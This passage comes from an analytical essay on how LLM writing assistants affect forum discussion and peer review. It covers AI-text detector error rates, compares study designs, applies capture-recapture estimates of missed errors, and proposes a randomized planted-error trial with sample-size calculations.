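Pangram and GPTZero also have a "mixed" label, which the table doesn't count as AI. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled 10.5% as human and most of the others as mixed. If a forum used Pangram to find people who had no help, it would wrongly include most of those who had only polished their text.

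Suppose 600 of a forum's posts are polished and 100 are drafts that an LLM wrote from the author's points. At the rates in the table, Pangram would flag about 19 polished posts and 93 drafts, so polished posts would make up 17% of its flags. MELD would flag 237 polished posts and 99 drafts, so they would make up 71%. Raising the threshold would remove some of the false flags, but the detectors would also miss more drafts, because the scores of the two kinds of text overlap.

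Even a perfect detector of LLM wording would miss arguments that people take from a model and retype.

The error rate also depends on which assistant the writer used. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two groups of users who prefer different models could therefore appear to differ in how much they let a model write. GigaCheck and MELD also give different results. Of 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, both flagged 12.2%, MELD alone flagged another 24.9%, and GigaCheck alone flagged 2.1%.

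These rates may not apply to long posts. Pangram scores a text in sections, and most of Saha and colleagues' reviews fit into one section. If a polished post has six sections, each with an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least half are flagged is about one in 2,000. But if an author's style triggers the detector in either every section or none, that chance is still 3%.

LLMs asked to polish a text sometimes draft new content without the author intending it. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs added new content more often when reviewers attached the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't tell the model to preserve the content.

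A forum could avoid many of these problems by asking authors for a record of what they wrote before using an assistant. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who generate or edit any part of a review with an LLM to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. People can fake such a record, which ICLR treats as misrepresentation. A forum with an assistant built into its editor could save the earlier draft automatically, though it would miss any drafts written elsewhere.

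### Ways to compare

| Design | Main bias | How one person's use reaches others |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after an assistant arrives | Other things change at the same time | Everyone reads assisted posts, so no unaffected group remains |
| Assisted and unassisted comments in one thread | Different kinds of people choose to use assistants | Later commenters build on or avoid points from assisted comments |
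| Staggered introduction | Early groups may differ, and effects may grow with time | People still waiting read the early users' arguments |
| Random assignment of users | Some people ignore their assignment | Both groups write in the same threads |
| Random assignment of threads | Some people ignore their thread's assignment | People carry ideas from one thread to another |

A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of LessWrong's March 2026 changes, because the new editor, the stricter rule and the lower rejection threshold all arrived together. The EA Forum would be an imperfect control, because some people post on both sites.

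Comparing comments in one thread removes differences between topics but, as with reviews of one paper, not between the people who wrote them.

A staggered introduction gives the assistant to different groups on different dates, ideally in random order. Comparisons between groups can still be misleading if the effect grows with use. Suppose the assistant reduces the number of distinct objections per thread by one in a group's first month of use and by two in its second, and group A starts a month before group B. When B starts, its threads lose one objection, and A's threads lose one more. Comparing the two changes would suggest that the assistant had no effect. The forum should therefore compare each group that starts only with groups that have not yet started.

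Random assignment deals with differences between people but doesn't ensure that they follow the policy they are assigned. Among reviewers whom ICML 2026 randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The two groups therefore differed by only about 13 assisted reviews per hundred. If using an LLM changed some outcome by 10 points, the groups would differ by only about 1.3 points. Detecting this would take roughly 60 times as many papers as detecting the full 10 points, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

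Assigning threads is better than assigning users when the outcome is measured for the whole thread, such as whether anyone found an error. A forum could also vary the share of people in each thread who have the assistant, to see how much it affects those without it. At ICML, the mix of reviewers under the two policies varied between papers, and Kim, Deng and colleagues found similar scores and decisions whatever the mix.

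### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment, which compares unassisted reviewing, open-ended chat and structured chat, avoids some of these problems. The organizers assign a condition separately for each paper a reviewer handles, so the same person may review one paper alone and another with an LLM. They can then compare the same reviewer's work across conditions. Reviewers and each paper's authors must agree to take part, and the organizers replace people's identities in the logs with random codes.

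The main risk is spillover, because a reviewer may learn from the LLM what to look for and apply it to the next paper they review without help. Reviewers could also consult another LLM when they are supposed to work alone, which the logs would not show. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

The area chairs might rate longer reviews higher whether or not they are more accurate. The experiment could also measure how much reviewers' critiques of the same paper overlap, but few papers may have two participating reviewers who both work without AI. If each reviewer is assigned independently to one of the three conditions with equal probability, both reviewers in a pair will work without AI one time in nine, and both will have an LLM four times in nine.

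NeurIPS also let authors get feedback, visible only to them, from a separate Google tool. If they used the feedback to correct mistakes, reviewers in every condition would have had fewer to find. The organizers had published no results by early December 2026.

### When a post looks better checked than it is

If two readers keep finding the same errors, they seem to be running out of errors to find. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes a formula based on this idea to the mathematician George Pólya. If one reader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

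ab / c.

The second reader found c of the first reader's a errors, a share of c/a. If that reader is equally good at finding all the other errors, the b errors they found are the same share of the total, so the estimated total is ab/c. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number that both readers missed as (a − c)(b − c)/c. Ecologists use the same method, which they call capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have also used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

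Suppose a post contains 20 errors. One reader finds 10 and another finds 8, including 4 that both find, so the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they find 14 different errors and miss 6.

Suppose instead that both readers use the same assistant, which leads them to the same places. They still find 10 and 8 errors, but 6 are now in common. The estimate falls to 80/6, or about 13, although there are still 20 errors. Since the readers have found 12 different errors between them, the estimate implies that they missed about one, when they actually missed 8.

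In this example, the readers' chances of finding each error have a correlation of about 0.41, which is within the range measured for AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and measured correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors that different AI reviewers found. Two systems with different designs but the same structured prompt had a correlation of 0.48, so a forum that gave everyone the same built-in prompt might make their criticisms more alike. People who use an assistant also read for themselves, so their findings would probably be less correlated than those of the AI reviewers.

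An assistant can make the estimate misleading in this way and still help readers find errors. If one reader found 13 errors and the other found 12, with 10 in common, they would have found 15 different errors, one more than without the assistant. The formula would still give an estimate of less than one remaining error, when there were five.

The estimate can also be too low without an assistant, because some errors are easier to find than others and everyone finds the easy ones. In some of the cases in *hazards of optimal proofreading*, assuming that every error was equally easy to find underestimated the number remaining by a factor of at least 2.5, and in one case by a factor of 22. Counting one error as two because readers described it differently raises the estimate.

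*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews a field that uses the same method to count patients. It recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check whether two of them depend on each other. A forum can instead plant a known number of errors. If the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, readers who find half of the planted errors have probably found about half of the real ones too. This works even if all the readers think alike.

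### A proposed trial

A forum could plant errors in posts to test whether groups of readers find more or fewer mistakes with an assistant. In the trial proposed here, authors would volunteer posts before publication. Two groups of four readers would discuss each post in separate closed threads, and a coin toss would decide which group had the assistant.

Each post would contain three planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers some templates, such as a number that contradicts the results, a claim that goes beyond the evidence or a reversed conclusion. An alignment forum would also need conceptual errors, such as a conclusion that relies on an assumption the post's author has already rejected. The author and a specialist should confirm that each change is an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors by hand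 and found that only 33 were clearly valid.

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes people make naturally, so some of the posts could be older ones whose authors later confirmed a serious error. The correction must be unknown to the readers and absent from the assistant's training data and web search results.

Readers would first submit their objections privately and then discuss the post for a week. The private objections would show how much people repeat each other, and the discussion would show what a thread catches. The trial would compare four outcomes:

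- the number of distinct objections in each thread;
- the share of known errors that each group finds;
- the number of false alarms, meaning objections that specialists judge to be wrong;
- the time until someone correctly identifies each error.

The specialists should not know which group made an objection. A model could rewrite all the objections in the same style to hide signs that an assistant was used, as long as someone checked that their meaning had not changed. A comparison of how long the groups take to find errors must include the errors that nobody finds. Otherwise, a group that found only the easy errors would look fast.

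The errors must be hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not so hard that nobody finds them. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. At that rate, a group of four readers would almost always miss it. For an unassisted group of four to find an error half the time, each reader would need about a 16% chance of finding it, assuming they worked independently. A small pilot could identify suitable errors.

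The number of posts needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between a post's two groups. Suppose each group finds half of the three errors on average, and that the chances of finding two errors in the same thread have a correlation of 0.2. Then

V = 2 × (0.25/3) × (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.23.

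Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 183 posts, and detecting 15 points would take about 81. These estimates assume the two groups are independent. Some posts are easier to check than others, which would reduce the number needed, but having the same readers check several posts would increase it.

With 183 posts, the trial would need 1,464 readings, or about 180 volunteers reading eight posts each. If the difference in the number of distinct objections between a post's two groups had a standard deviation of five, the same trial could detect a loss of about one objection per thread, roughly the size of the drop at ICLR in 2027.

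If some readers secretly used assistants, the trial would need many more posts. If 80% of readers with access used the assistant and 20% of the others used one of their own, the measured effect would shrink from 10 points to 6, and the trial would need about 510 posts. The organizers could reduce this problem by supervising the reading sessions. They should still compare the groups as assigned, because dropping people who broke the rules would undo the randomization.

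Everyone would have to consent before taking part. Readers would know that some posts contain planted errors and that a coin toss decides who gets the assistant. They might search harder than usual, so the trial would measure the difference between the groups better than the number of errors readers catch in a normal thread. Authors would approve every change to their posts, and the forum would publish only the corrected versions. An ethics committee should review the plan first, as one did for an experiment, described in slides published by NeurIPS, that used planted errors and 79 reviews.

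The organizers should decide in advance what would count as harm. The strongest support for the worry would be assisted readers finding more errors individually while their groups find fewer. For example, each assisted reader might find 20% of the errors instead of 16%, while each group finds only 40% instead of 50%. Longer delays or more false alarms would also count against the assistant, because both use up readers' attention.

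If assisted groups found clearly more of the planted errors without more false alarms or delay, that would count against the worry, even if their objections overlapped more. If they raised fewer distinct objections but found as many planted errors, the assistant would have made the discussion more uniform without making it worse at catching those errors. The organizers would then need to check whether the missing objections were trivial or were good points unrelated to the planted errors.

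A difference near zero would be harder to interpret. With 183 posts, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points on either side, so the trial could not rule out a loss of five points unless the assisted groups did at least two points better.
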